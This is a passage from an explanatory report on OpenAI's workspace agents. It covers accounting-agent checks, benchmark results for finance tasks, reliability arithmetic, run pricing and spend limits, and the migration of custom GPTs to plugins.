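| Payment from a customer that the bank has not yet processed | +$400 | |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | | −$50 |
| Corrected balance | $48,150 | $48,150 |

The first two differences will disappear when the bank processes the payments. The fee is missing from the ledger, so the agent prepares a journal entry, which records a change as equal debits and credits. This entry adds $50 to bank charges and subtracts $50 from cash.

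The third task, variance analysis, compares actual figures with a budget or an earlier period and explains the differences. If Brightwell spent $12,000 on freight against a budget of $9,000, the agent might find an unplanned timber delivery that cost $2,600, which would leave $400 of the difference still to explain.

### What control totals catch

OpenAI says the agent's workpapers include control totals, which are counts or sums that should match before and after a stage of the work. A reviewer can compare them to check whether anything went missing.

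Brightwell's purchasing system lists 212 supplier invoices for November, totalling $86,300. If the agent's journal entries cover 211 invoices totalling $84,900, Leila can tell without reading those 211 that the agent has probably missed one invoice for $1,400. She couldn't tell from the entries alone, because leaving out an invoice removes the same amount from the debits and the credits, so they still balance.

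Leila should take the expected totals directly from the purchasing system. If the agent failed to load one invoice and then counted the invoices it had loaded, its totals would match each other and both would be wrong.

Control totals also miss amounts recorded in the wrong account. If the agent records a $1,400 repair as new equipment, Brightwell's profit will be too high, but the number of invoices and their total will still be correct.

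### What OpenAI has published about errors

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for its accounting agent or any other workspace agent. The analytics it described at launch count an agent's runs and users but don't measure whether its work is correct.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has suggested ways to measure quality. *A scorecard for the AI age* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes counting how many results are ready to use, how many need correction and how many a person has to finish. For the close, *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (Friar, 2026) suggests tracking measures such as the share of transactions reconciled automatically and the number of exceptions that need review. Friar gives no results for OpenAI on any of these measures, and an OpenAI page presenting 16 of its finance team's workflows has no accuracy figures either.

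Friar says AI prepares a first explanation and flags exceptions, while finance staff check the numbers and sign off. Fortune (2026) covered a presentation by OpenAI's finance team and reported that ChatGPT Work does not replace a controller's sign-off, but the presenters said little about how to audit an agent's decisions.

### A test built around the month-end close

The closest independent evidence comes from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training AI, built it with the finance software company Ramp. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies at month end and include reconciliations, journal entries and variance analysis.

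The model gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself, an average of 7.5 per task. It can use accounting software, spreadsheets, email and code. For each task, experts wrote an average of about 14 criteria that a correct answer must meet. A separate AI model graded the answers, and its decisions matched human experts' 97% of the time.

Nine models attempted every task eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. Both did better on reconciliations, at 59.4% and 55.3%, and worst on schedules and accruals, which include estimating costs a company has incurred but not yet been billed for.

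Far fewer answers were completely correct. The best model on this measure, Muse Spark 1.1, got 21.5% of tasks fully right at least once in eight attempts. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right all eight times, and for 58% of the tasks, no model gave a fully correct answer on any attempt.

Scores have risen since July. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which by November included Claude Fable 5.2, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 71.5% of criteria met, and Fable 5.2 third, with 70.4%. A change in the test, which now has 100 tasks, may explain some of the increase. None of the top five models is OpenAI's, so a workspace agent may score lower. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

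An ordinary close may be easier than the benchmark, because Mercor selected material on which three earlier models had done badly. Mercor also left out any task that required asking a person for clarification, something Leila's agent could do.

One of the published attempts shows why a successful reconciliation can be misleading. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a fictional law firm recorded costs it had paid for clients and could recover from them. Such costs belong on the balance sheet as an asset. The detailed record and the ledger both showed zero, and the model reported that they matched. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses, so both totals were wrong and comparing them could not reveal the error. The model had found the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money.

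Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Most of each model's failures were mistakes in reasoning, and none involved tool use. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

### Other tests of office and finance work

Models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as an expert's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In Mercor's more recent runs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% and GPT-6 Astra 86.7%, though Mercor's grading may differ from the original. Opus 5.5 scored only 75.8% on an extended version for which Mercor wrote 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or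 the models may have learned from the public ones. GDPval is also limited evidence about accounting, since only five of its 220 public tasks are for accountants and auditors.

The APEX-Agents benchmark tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In January, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best model fully completed 24.0% of 480 tasks on a single attempt. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2%, but *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, also from Mercor, explains that this is the average share of criteria met. The two scores can't be compared directly to measure progress, because a model could meet 84% of the criteria on every task without fully completing any of them.

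Results are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges decide whether a client would accept an agent's work in place of a professional's. The index consists of 240 freelance projects that took people a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), found that even the best agents produced acceptable work on less than 3% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Scale Labs has not yet listed results for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the projects involve design, video or architecture, so the results are weak evidence about bookkeeping.

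DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests AI models on 101 short bookkeeping tasks, 12 of them on the month-end close. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best score of 77.3%. By August the best score was 84.2%, from Grok 4.5, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026). DualEntry has an interest in showing that general-purpose models need accounting software around them.

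### From a test score to a monthly job

Two agents with the same average score can need different amounts of checking. If one always fails at accruals and does everything else correctly, Leila can do the accruals herself, but if the other fails at a different task each month, she has to check everything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for measuring consistency separately from accuracy.

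Their current measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is an agent's success rate when it repeats the same task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are perfectly consistent.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of new models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. The tasks were customer service and general research, and the results don't cover the GPT-6 models, so they are only indirect evidence about an accounting agent today.

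*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that benchmark tasks also tend to be clearly defined and self-contained. At Brightwell, November's closing balances become December's opening balances, so a mistake can carry over into the next close. On the other hand, Leila can give her agent Brightwell's procedures and correct its instructions when it gets something wrong. The models in APEX-Accounting had no such help from one attempt to the next.

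A good record at Brightwell would take a long time to build. An agent that gets each monthly close right 90% of the time has only about a 28% chance of completing 12 closes without an error (0.9¹²). An agent that fails one month in five still has about a 7% chance of a perfect year.

Leila can learn more quickly by running the agent a few times on each of several past closes, similar to testing the metrics agent on past weeks. The agent must not have access to the approved accounts during the test. She could sort the results into OpenAI's three categories and note which task caused each correction.

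### How errors compound over many steps

A close involves many small steps, such as finding a file, choosing the right dates and matching a payment to an invoice. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 61%.

The 99% is only an illustration, but 50 steps is realistic. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, counted the average number of turns that models took on a GDPval task: 24 for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. If each turn had a 99% chance of being right, all 24 turns would be right about 79% of the time, and all 60 about 55%.

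Checks can improve these odds considerably. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *c* of errors, and the agent then retries the step once. If *q* is the chance of an error and *r* is the chance that the retry is also wrong, the step ends up right with probability

1 − *q*(1 − *c* + *cr*).

With *q* at 1%, and assuming that the check never rejects correct work, the results for 50 steps are:

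| Check after each step | Chance that a retry is also wrong | Chance that all 50 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | No retry | 61% |
| Catches half of errors | 1% | 78% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 1% | 95% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 50% | 76% |

The last row matters because a model that misinterprets something may repeat the error, and a second model may make the same error. In one APEX-Accounting task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the company's total.

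A single check at the end is less effective than earlier checks at producing correct accounts, but it can still stop wrong ones. Of 100 runs without earlier checks, about 39 would contain an error. A final check that catches 90% of bad runs would send about 35 of them back to Leila to correct and let four through.

Real errors are often correlated. If the agent uses October's exchange rate by mistake, for example, every foreign invoice will be wrong. For the same average error rate, correlated errors leave more runs completely correct but make the bad ones worse.

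The type of check also matters. Benchek and colleagues ran the models in a more elaborate program that blocked repeated tool requests and checked that requests were valid. This raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points, probably because most mistakes were in the reasoning. The Center for AI Safety got better results on freelance projects by having a second agent criticise the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. But the center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's finished projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%.

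Leila could therefore let software compare control totals after each stage and have the agent redo any stage whose totals don't match. She should spend her own time on decisions that totals can't test, such as whether a cost is a repair or new equipment. Approving journal entries one at a time would not reveal entries the agent left out.

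## Rippling's sales agent: time saved and the price of runs

The time Leila spends checking her agent's accounts must be subtracted from any time the agent saves her. OpenAI's launch announcement included an estimate of time saved from one customer, Rippling, which sells payroll and other business software.

Ankur Bhatt, who works in AI engineering at Rippling, told OpenAI that a sales consultant there had built and tested an agent without help from an engineering team. The agent researches potential customers, summarises sales calls recorded in Gong, and posts a brief on each deal to the team's Slack. Bhatt said this work used to take sales representatives 5 to 6 hours a week and now happens automatically for every deal.

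### What the figure leaves out

It is unclear whether the 5 to 6 hours a week refers to each representative or the whole team. Six hours is 15% of one person's 40-hour week, but only 1.5% of the combined hours of a team of ten. Bhatt didn't give the number of representatives or explain how Rippling measured the time.

The figure also appears to be the time the work took before, which is not the same as the time saved. Somebody still has to read the briefs and check anything important in them. If the old work took *h* hours a week, and the agent writes *n* briefs that each take *r* minutes to check, the weekly saving is

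*h* − *nr*/60 hours.

Suppose a representative used to spend five hours a week on this work and now gets 20 briefs a week from the agent. If each brief takes 3 minutes to check, checking takes one hour and the representative saves four, but at 15 minutes each it takes all five hours and saves no time. The time the consultant spends building and correcting the agent would also reduce the savings.

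There was also no comparison group. Rippling was an early tester whose comments OpenAI chose to publish, so its results may be better than average. A fairer test would give the agent to half the representatives, chosen at random, and to the rest a month later. Both groups would record the time they spent preparing for calls, including time spent checking the agent's briefs. Rippling would also need to compare the quality of the briefs or the number of deals won, because a brief written faster might still leave out the customer's main objection.

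A later customer comment is even less specific about time. When OpenAI announced new spending controls in June, it quoted Ryan Oksenhorn, co-founder of the drone delivery company Zipline, as saying that the controls and usage data were helping Zipline raise productivity faster. His comment gave no figure and was about Codex, not workspace agents.

### When charging began

OpenAI extended the free period to 6 July in its release notes of 21 May, two weeks after charging was due to start. It didn't say whether it had charged for runs in between, though the word "extended" suggests they were free.

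On 6 July, OpenAI announced that agent runs in Enterprise workspaces now used credits, the units it uses to bill for usage. Enterprise customers on credit billing buy a shared pool of credits as part of their contract, while some Enterprise agreements charge for usage directly in US dollars.

OpenAI lists a Standard seat on the Business plan at $25 per user a month, or $20 on an annual plan. The seat includes a usage allowance that agents share with Codex, ChatGPT Work and the Excel, Word and PowerPoint add-ins. Once a user exceeds it, the workspace can buy credits for further use. Without credits, the feature stops until the allowance renews or an owner adds some, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. OpenAI's rate card doesn't give the allowance in credits, so a team can't calculate in advance how many runs the allowance covers.

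It is unclear whether OpenAI charges Edu workspaces for agent runs. In its 6 July notice, OpenAI listed both Enterprise and Edu under the new Excel prices but only Enterprise under agents. Its current rate card applies the agent rates to Business and Enterprise, although the card's introduction also covers Edu. Agent runs may still be free for Edu, or OpenAI may have left Edu out by mistake. An Edu administrator could run one agent and check whether it uses any credits from the pool.

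Runs in Slack may have been free at first. Shortly before charging began, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Business, Enterprise/Edu)* listed runs started outside ChatGPT as free until June. The current card doesn't include this exception, so a run in Slack presumably costs the same as one in ChatGPT.

### What one run costs

OpenAI charges for runs by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. OpenAI charges less for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, because it can reuse some of the earlier computation.

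Caching matters a lot for agents because the model processes the growing prompt again on each pass of the loop. Ten passes with an average prompt of 40,000 tokens add up to 400,000 input tokens, but most of that is repeated text.

For an example, assume that 300,000 of those 400,000 tokens are cached and that the agent writes 20,000 tokens. At the GPT-5.6 rates on OpenAI's current rate card, the run costs 23 credits:

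| | Tokens | Credits per million | Credits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Input, cached | 300,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Output | 20,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Total | 420,000 | | 23 |

This is near the top of the 5 to 25 credits that OpenAI considers typical for a run. Without caching, the same run would cost 50 credits. The output makes up less than 5% of the tokens but costs as much as all the uncached input, so asking for a shorter report can save more credits than cutting a page or two from the instructions.

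OpenAI charges customers who pay in dollars $4, $0.40 and $20 per million tokens for the same three categories, so this run costs them $0.92. Higher reasoning effort doesn't change the rate in either system, but it can make the model use more tokens. Dollar customers also pay one cent for each web search, plus the cost of the text it returns, and 10% more for processing in a particular region.

In dollar agreements, OpenAI also doubles the input rates and raises the output rate by half for prompts above 272,000 tokens. This surcharge wouldn't affect the example if the threshold applies to each request, as OpenAI's wording suggests, because no single prompt comes close to that size. OpenAI exempts Codex from the surcharge when people sign in with ChatGPT, but doesn't specify whether the exemption covers workspace agents.

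Prices have fallen since the summer. The same run would have cost 31.25 credits at the GPT-5.5 rates that OpenAI published before it began charging. The current rates may be temporary, because they match the Codex rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as promotional and guarantees only until 21 November.

GPT-5.6 is the only model with an agent rate on the current rate card. This suggests that workspace agents can't use the GPT-6 models, including GPT-6 Astra, which resisted prompt injection far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Customers may also pay more as a result. The same tokens would cost 10.75 credits on GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, less than half as much, though that model might need more or fewer tokens for the job.

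### A weekly report and a busy Slack channel

Ana's metrics agent runs once a week. Suppose Maya's feedback agent responds to every message in a Slack channel that gets 200 messages every day. The table compares the two agents over four weeks, assuming that each message starts one run and that no Business allowance covers any of the cost.

| Use | Runs | Credits | Cost in a dollar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
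| Weekly report, 23 credits a run | 4 | 92 | $3.68 |
| 200 messages a day, 23 credits a run | 5,600 | 128,800 | $5,152 |
| 200 messages a day, 5 credits a run | 5,600 | 28,000 | $1,120 |
| 40 mentions a day, 23 credits a run | 1,120 | 25,760 | $1,030 |

The dollar column shows what the same tokens would cost a customer billed in dollars, at $1 for every 25 credits' worth. It does not show the price of the credits themselves, which depends on the customer's contract. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* warns against assuming a general conversion rate.

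The second row probably overstates the Slack agent's cost, because answering a short question should take fewer tokens than writing a report with charts. The third row uses the bottom of OpenAI's typical range. Even so, the Slack agent costs about 300 times as much as the weekly report.

The last row shows the effect of having the agent respond only when someone mentions it. Otherwise, if 160 of the 200 daily messages are remarks like "thanks" or "I'll look into it", Maya would pay for a model to read them. OpenAI doesn't specify what it charges when an agent reads a message and doesn't reply, but this presumably uses some tokens.

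For most office work, the price of a run is small compared with the cost of someone's time. If an employee costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, a $0.92 run pays for itself if it saves 55 seconds. At this price, a sales team that produces 20 briefs a week would pay $18.40, compared with $300 for the five hours a representative used to spend on them. Spending an extra minute checking each brief would cost $20, more than the runs.

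The calculation is less favourable for a channel full of chatter. At $0.92 a message, 200 messages cost $184 a day. If only 40 of the replies are useful, each has to save someone about 4.6 minutes to cover the cost. Many would probably save that much, but a team should check that they do before letting the agent respond to every message.

### Limits for people and workspaces

In June, OpenAI let Enterprise and Edu administrators set monthly usage limits at three levels. An individual limit takes priority. If a person has none, the highest limit among their groups applies, and people with neither get the workspace default.

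Suppose Omar sets a default of 5,000 credits for everyone at Brightwell, 7,000 for the finance group and 8,000 for the smaller group that works on the month-end close. Leila belongs to both groups, so she can use 8,000. If Omar gives her an individual limit of 6,000, that limit applies instead.

The workspace default applies to each person separately and doesn't cap Brightwell's total spending, so 30 people with 5,000 credits each could use 150,000 between them. To cap the total, Omar needs the overage limit, which controls how much the workspace can use after its shared pool runs out. OpenAI sets this to "No limit" by default, so runs can continue and OpenAI may bill Brightwell for them. Setting it to 0 blocks new requests once the pool is empty.

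In the settings for groups, however, "No limit" removes only the group's own limit, so its members go back to the workspace default.

Workspaces that pay in dollars have a monthly budget instead of an overage limit. The budget isn't set automatically either, and an overage limit set while the workspace paid in credits doesn't carry over. Both systems offer usage alerts, but the alerts don't stop usage.

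A run that starts just below one of these limits can end above it, because OpenAI may not know how much a task costs until it finishes.

On the Business plan, owners and administrators can set monthly credit limits for each type of seat and for individual users, according to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*. There are no limits by default, and limits can't be set for groups. Owners can also turn on automatic reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen minimum. If they leave the monthly recharge limit blank, automatic reload can charge the company's card any number of times. A small company trying out a Slack agent would be safer buying a fixed number of credits and leaving automatic reload off.

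### Still no cap for a single agent

By November, customers apparently still couldn't set a budget or spending alert for an individual agent, a gap OpenAI had acknowledged in April. OpenAI doesn't list a per-agent spending cap in its guide to usage limits or in the November version of its help article on agents.

Limits on people are a poor substitute because it isn't always clear whose limit a run counts towards. A scheduled agent runs as the person who created the schedule, so it presumably uses that person's credits. OpenAI doesn't specify whether usage in Slack counts towards the agent's owner, the person who sent the message or only the workspace. If it counts towards Maya, the owner, and her limit is 6,000 credits, the agent would stop on its second day, after about 260 messages at 23 credits each, and she might be unable to use ChatGPT Work for the rest of the month. If it counts towards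 the people who send the messages, 40 colleagues could each stay well within their limits while the agent used 128,800 credits in four weeks.

Administrators can find expensive agents more easily than in April, when OpenAI showed only the total credits used by all agents. The analytics it added in June include credit usage and a leaderboard of agents, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether the leaderboard ranks them by credits. The builder's analytics page still covers only runs and users. Before opening an agent to a whole department, an administrator could run it 20 times on typical requests, note how many credits the workspace used and multiply the average per run by the expected number of runs. If the result is too high, the builder can lower the reasoning effort, schedule the agent less often or set it to run only when mentioned in Slack.

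## Custom GPTs: from planned conversion to replacement by plugins

OpenAI charges for agent runs, but even people with free ChatGPT accounts can use custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that builders configure for a particular purpose.

Suppose Ines, who works in HR at Brightwell, built a GPT called Policy Helper. She attached the staff handbook and travel policy. She instructed it to answer only from those files, to name the section it used and to refer people to HR if the files don't cover their question. A colleague can open Policy Helper and ask whether unused holiday carries over to next year.

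OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists the other things a builder can add, including sample questions, web search and image generation. A GPT can use apps or custom actions to reach outside software, but not both at once. A custom action is a connection the builder sets up to another program's interface. Ines added one that looks up how many days of holiday a person has left.

A custom GPT doesn't remember earlier conversations. If a colleague tells Policy Helper on Monday that she works part-time, she has to repeat it in a new conversation on Tuesday.

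| | Custom GPT | Workspace agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A person's message | A message, a schedule or other software |
| Memory between conversations | None | Optional, separate for each ChatGPT user and Slack channel |
| Connections to outside software | Apps or custom actions | Apps and custom MCP connections |
| Sharing | From one person to the public GPT Store | Within the workspace, including Slack |
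| Cost | Part of ordinary ChatGPT use | A charge for each run, after any allowance |
| Plans | All, though many accounts can no longer create one | Business, Enterprise and Edu |

When OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, it said people had created more than 3 million GPTs. *Custom GPTs abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language guide to the retirement, compares this figure with an outside estimate from a few weeks later of about 159,000 active GPTs in the store. Many of the rest were probably private or abandoned.

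### What OpenAI promised in April

When OpenAI called workspace agents "an evolution of GPTs" and promised that converting GPTs to them would be easy, it set no date for releasing the converter or retiring custom GPTs.

Some coverage went further, and VentureBeat's headline called the agents a successor to custom GPTs. A blog post, *Custom GPTs Are Dead. Here's What Replaces Them*, called them the "official successor", cited VentureBeat for the claim that migration would become compulsory, and told businesses they had two weeks to decide what to do. The two weeks were the time left before OpenAI planned to start charging for agents, and GPTs kept working after that. Other advice at the time was to leave a useful GPT alone until the converter arrived, which seemed likely by September.

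The writers who predicted the end of GPTs were right but misjudged what would replace them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a tool for converting GPTs into workspace agents. In its help articles on GPTs, it now directs people to plugins.

### The retirement timetable

People with personal accounts were the first to lose the ability to create GPTs. By 18 August, OpenAI's help article on creating GPTs said that users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could not create new ones, as a user noted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum. Subscribers could still use their existing GPTs, and edit them if their plan allowed it.

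On 11 September, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs and provide a way to move them to plugins. A plugin can combine skills, reference files and apps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) describes the new system as spanning ChatGPT and Codex. The name is confusing because an earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT plugins, also connected ChatGPT to outside services. According to Coursera, OpenAI discontinued those plugins in April 2024, and custom GPTs took their place.

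The detailed timetable is for Enterprise workspaces:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2026 | Planned start of migration to plugins |
| 26 October 2026 | End of new GPTs in affected workspaces |
| 11 December 2026 | Standard retirement date |
| February 2027 | Retirement for workspaces with an approved deferral and for FedRAMP workspaces |

FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for cloud services, and workspaces in this category can still create GPTs for now.

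OpenAI has changed some of these dates. Pickaxe, a software vendor, reported an earlier schedule in which migration started on 17 September and creation ended on 25 September, so Enterprise builders gained an extra month to create GPTs. The February date may have moved too. OpenAI's release notes and its general article on GPTs give 11 February, but Januschewsky found 28 February in OpenAI's retirement FAQ on 7 December. OpenAI probably set the 28 February date more recently. It tells administrators to follow the notice for their own workspace.

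The retirement covers every ChatGPT plan, and Januschewsky gives 11 December as the date for all of them, apart from the exceptions in February. In September, OpenAI told Edu workspaces to follow their own notices.

OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* states that a public GPT follows the retirement timetable of the workspace where its creator built it, even for users on other plans. A student with a free account could therefore lose a GPT because a company retired it, and may not be able to use the plugin that replaces it.

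### What migration carries over

To migrate a GPT to a plugin, its creator opens "My GPTs" and selects the migration option. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* adds that a workspace administrator can do this too, but only a workspace owner can retrieve the full list of GPTs for a bulk migration. This list should include GPTs whose creators have left, because ChatGPT passes those to a workspace owner and marks them as unassigned.

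Januschewsky worked through OpenAI's FAQ and listed what happens to each part:

| Part of the GPT | After migration |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill in the plugin |
| Attached files | Become the plugin's reference files |
| Connected apps | Move to the plugin |
| Unpublished changes | Lost, because ChatGPT copies the last published version |
| Custom actions | Need rebuilding |
| Choice of model | Lost |
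| Sharing settings and public link | Lost, because the plugin starts private |
| Past conversations | Stay in each user's history |

The custom actions are likely to take the most work. Januschewsky compares a GPT that loses its link to a calendar or customer database to an assistant without hands. If no ready-made app connects to the same software, the company will have to run an MCP server, which a developer may need to build. Policy Helper's instructions may move in minutes, but restoring its holiday lookup could take much longer.

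Scripts in the plugin may not run either. According to Januschewsky, ChatGPT can currently read a plugin's reference files in ordinary conversations but can't run its scripts.

OpenAI does not explain in the FAQ what will happen to the instructions and files of a GPT that nobody migrates, so Januschewsky recommends copying them before the deadline. Blanco (2026) warns in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that people who open an old GPT link after the deadline will find an inaccessible page.

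### Complaints from builders

The largest discussion of the migration on OpenAI's forum is about access. It grew from 44 replies in mid-October to 112 by 18 November. One builder there described a month of migration work as a dead end. Another complained that Plugin Creator, OpenAI's tool for making plugins, has no way to delete a skill or file, so mistakes are effectively permanent. A third said OpenAI had rejected a plugin for accepting the names of medicines and medical conditions, although similar plugins were already available.

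People whose migration went smoothly have little reason to post about it, so these complaints don't show how often migration fails. But they suggest that builders who offer a GPT to the public face more work than those who share one with colleagues.

It is also unclear what individual subscribers can use instead. OpenAI lists skills as available to eligible Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu users, and says elsewhere that whether users can migrate depends on their account. Vickey, who has created hundreds of GPTs, points out that moving to the Business plan may mean paying for at least two seats, which would double the cost for someone who works alone. Vickey is saving each GPT's instructions and files to Google Drive and deciding which GPTs are worth turning into skills.

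### Policy Helper as a plugin

Ines first publishes any changes she wants to keep, since the migration doesn't include drafts. She then migrates Policy Helper and tests the plugin with questions that colleagues often ask. She has to ask her colleagues for these questions, because OpenAI doesn't let builders read other people's conversations with their GPTs.

Her test should include questions that don't mention policy. OpenAI applies a GPT's instructions to every conversation with it. OpenAI tells developers that a plugin initially gives the model only each skill's name and description, and that the model loads the full instructions when a request matches the skill or the user calls it directly.

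If Ines describes the skill as "Answers questions about HR policy", and a colleague asks ChatGPT "Can I bring my dog on Friday?", the model may not connect the two. It might give sensible general advice about dogs in offices without opening Brightwell's handbook, and the colleague would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Ines can reduce this risk by listing topics such as leave, expenses and pets in the description, and by asking colleagues to call the plugin by name.

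She then has to share the plugin, because the GPT's users don't get access automatically. Omar, who runs the workspace, can make the plugin available to particular roles or install it for them. OpenAI has let Enterprise administrators do this since October.

After migration, Brightwell will have two versions of Policy Helper, the plugin and the original GPT, until the GPT is retired. The GPT will keep working but become read-only. If HR changes the rule on unused holiday before then, Ines can update the plugin but not the GPT, which will keep giving the old answer. It would be sensible to migrate shortly before any planned change to the handbook and to tell people to stop using the GPT as soon as the plugin works.

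### Policy Helper as a workspace agent

Without a converter, Ines has to build the agent herself, mostly by pasting in the instructions and attaching the same two files. She could also connect the agent to the HR system if Brightwell has a suitable app or MCP server.

The agent can do things that neither the GPT nor the plugin can do by itself. Ines could put it in the company's HR Slack channel, where it would answer questions as they came in. She could also schedule it to send her a list every Friday of questions the handbook didn't answer, as long as it had somewhere to record them. The list would help her improve the handbook.

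Ines would do better to offer the holiday lookup only in ChatGPT, because the shared account that Slack requires might let one colleague find out another's balance.

Each answer would also cost money. If colleagues ask 30 questions a day, the agent will handle 600 in a month with 20 working days. At OpenAI's typical 5 to 25 credits a run, that is 3,000 to 15,000 credits, or roughly $120 to $600 under a dollar agreement. The plugin presumably adds no such charge when people use it in an ordinary conversation.

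The plugin is the better replacement if Policy Helper only has to answer questions in ChatGPT, but the agent makes more sense if HR wants the Friday list or answers in Slack. Ines may be able to use both without maintaining two sets of instructions, because agents can use skills. OpenAI doesn't specify whether builders can add a skill from a migrated GPT to an agent, so she would have to check.

### How far the agents succeeded GPTs

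Workspace agents build on the same basic idea as custom GPTs but let a team do more with it. An agent is a natural successor to a GPT that people used for one step in a longer process, such as drafting a weekly report that someone then had to save and send.

Workspace agents did not become the general replacement for custom GPTs that some April coverage predicted. Agents were never available on personal plans, so they couldn't replace GPTs for everyone. Many GPTs also only answer questions or help with writing, and most people don't need a product that charges for each run and can act in other software for those tasks. This may be why OpenAI chose plugins, though it doesn't appear to have explained why it dropped the conversion it promised in April.

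## ChatGPT Work and team tasks: OpenAI's later products for the same jobs

Plugins replaced custom GPTs, and OpenAI has since released several other products that can do the jobs it advertised for workspace agents in April. Since the end of September, a team on the Enterprise plan has had at least two ways besides workspace agents to automate a weekly Slack post.

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work* (Hale, 2026) describes it as a new agentic interface within ChatGPT for desktop, mobile and web. A person can ask for something that takes many steps, such as a presentation or a spreadsheet, without building or publishing anything first. Work produces it using that person's connected apps and a browser.

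Some of this overlaps with the agents. On 10 September OpenAI introduced a Data plugin for Work and Codex that investigates changes in business data and produces reports or interactive dashboards, using the team's own metric definitions. Ana could get most of her Friday report this way, though she would have to ask for it each week or schedule it.

Unlike agents, Work is on by default for Enterprise and Edu members, though administrators can turn it off, according to OpenAI's release notes of 23 July.

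### Scheduled and event-triggered tasks

A scheduled task is a request that ChatGPT carries out later or repeatedly, such as summarising a person's unread email every morning. It belongs to one person and uses that person's apps. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists the feature for every plan from Free to Enterprise. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and eligible paid plans allow hourly runs. The limit on active tasks is 3 on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise.

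On 25 August OpenAI added event-triggered tasks, which run in Work when something happens in another app. The event can be a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). The tasks are available on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, but Enterprise and Edu administrators have to enable them.

These tasks could do part of the job of Maya's feedback agent, which reads complaints in Slack as they arrive. Her channel gets 200 messages a day. OpenAI allows up to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a person's tasks, but only the hourly limit matters, because 30 runs an hour for 24 hours is 720. A bad software update could easily bring more than 30 complaints in an hour, though ChatGPT may group several events into one run.

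The August update also let members of Enterprise and Edu workspaces share tasks as templates. Each shared link contains a snapshot of the task's title, instructions, schedule and time zone. A colleague who opens it can schedule a separate copy, which uses the colleague's own apps and counts towards the colleague's limit. The snapshot leaves out attached files, saved memories and earlier results, so a task that depends on an attached scoring sheet won't work properly until the colleague supplies the sheet.

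### The releases of 29 September

OpenAI announced more than 20 products and features at DevDay, its conference for developers, on 29 September. Several were for teams.

Team tasks are recurring jobs that a group maintains together. They are available only on the Enterprise plan and run on a schedule or a supported trigger. OpenAI says authorised teammates can review the results and update the instructions, so maintaining a task doesn't depend on one person. An administrator configures connections to company software, and a team's owner can then enable eligible connections for that team. The task uses the account the company has approved, so teammates don't each have to connect their own.

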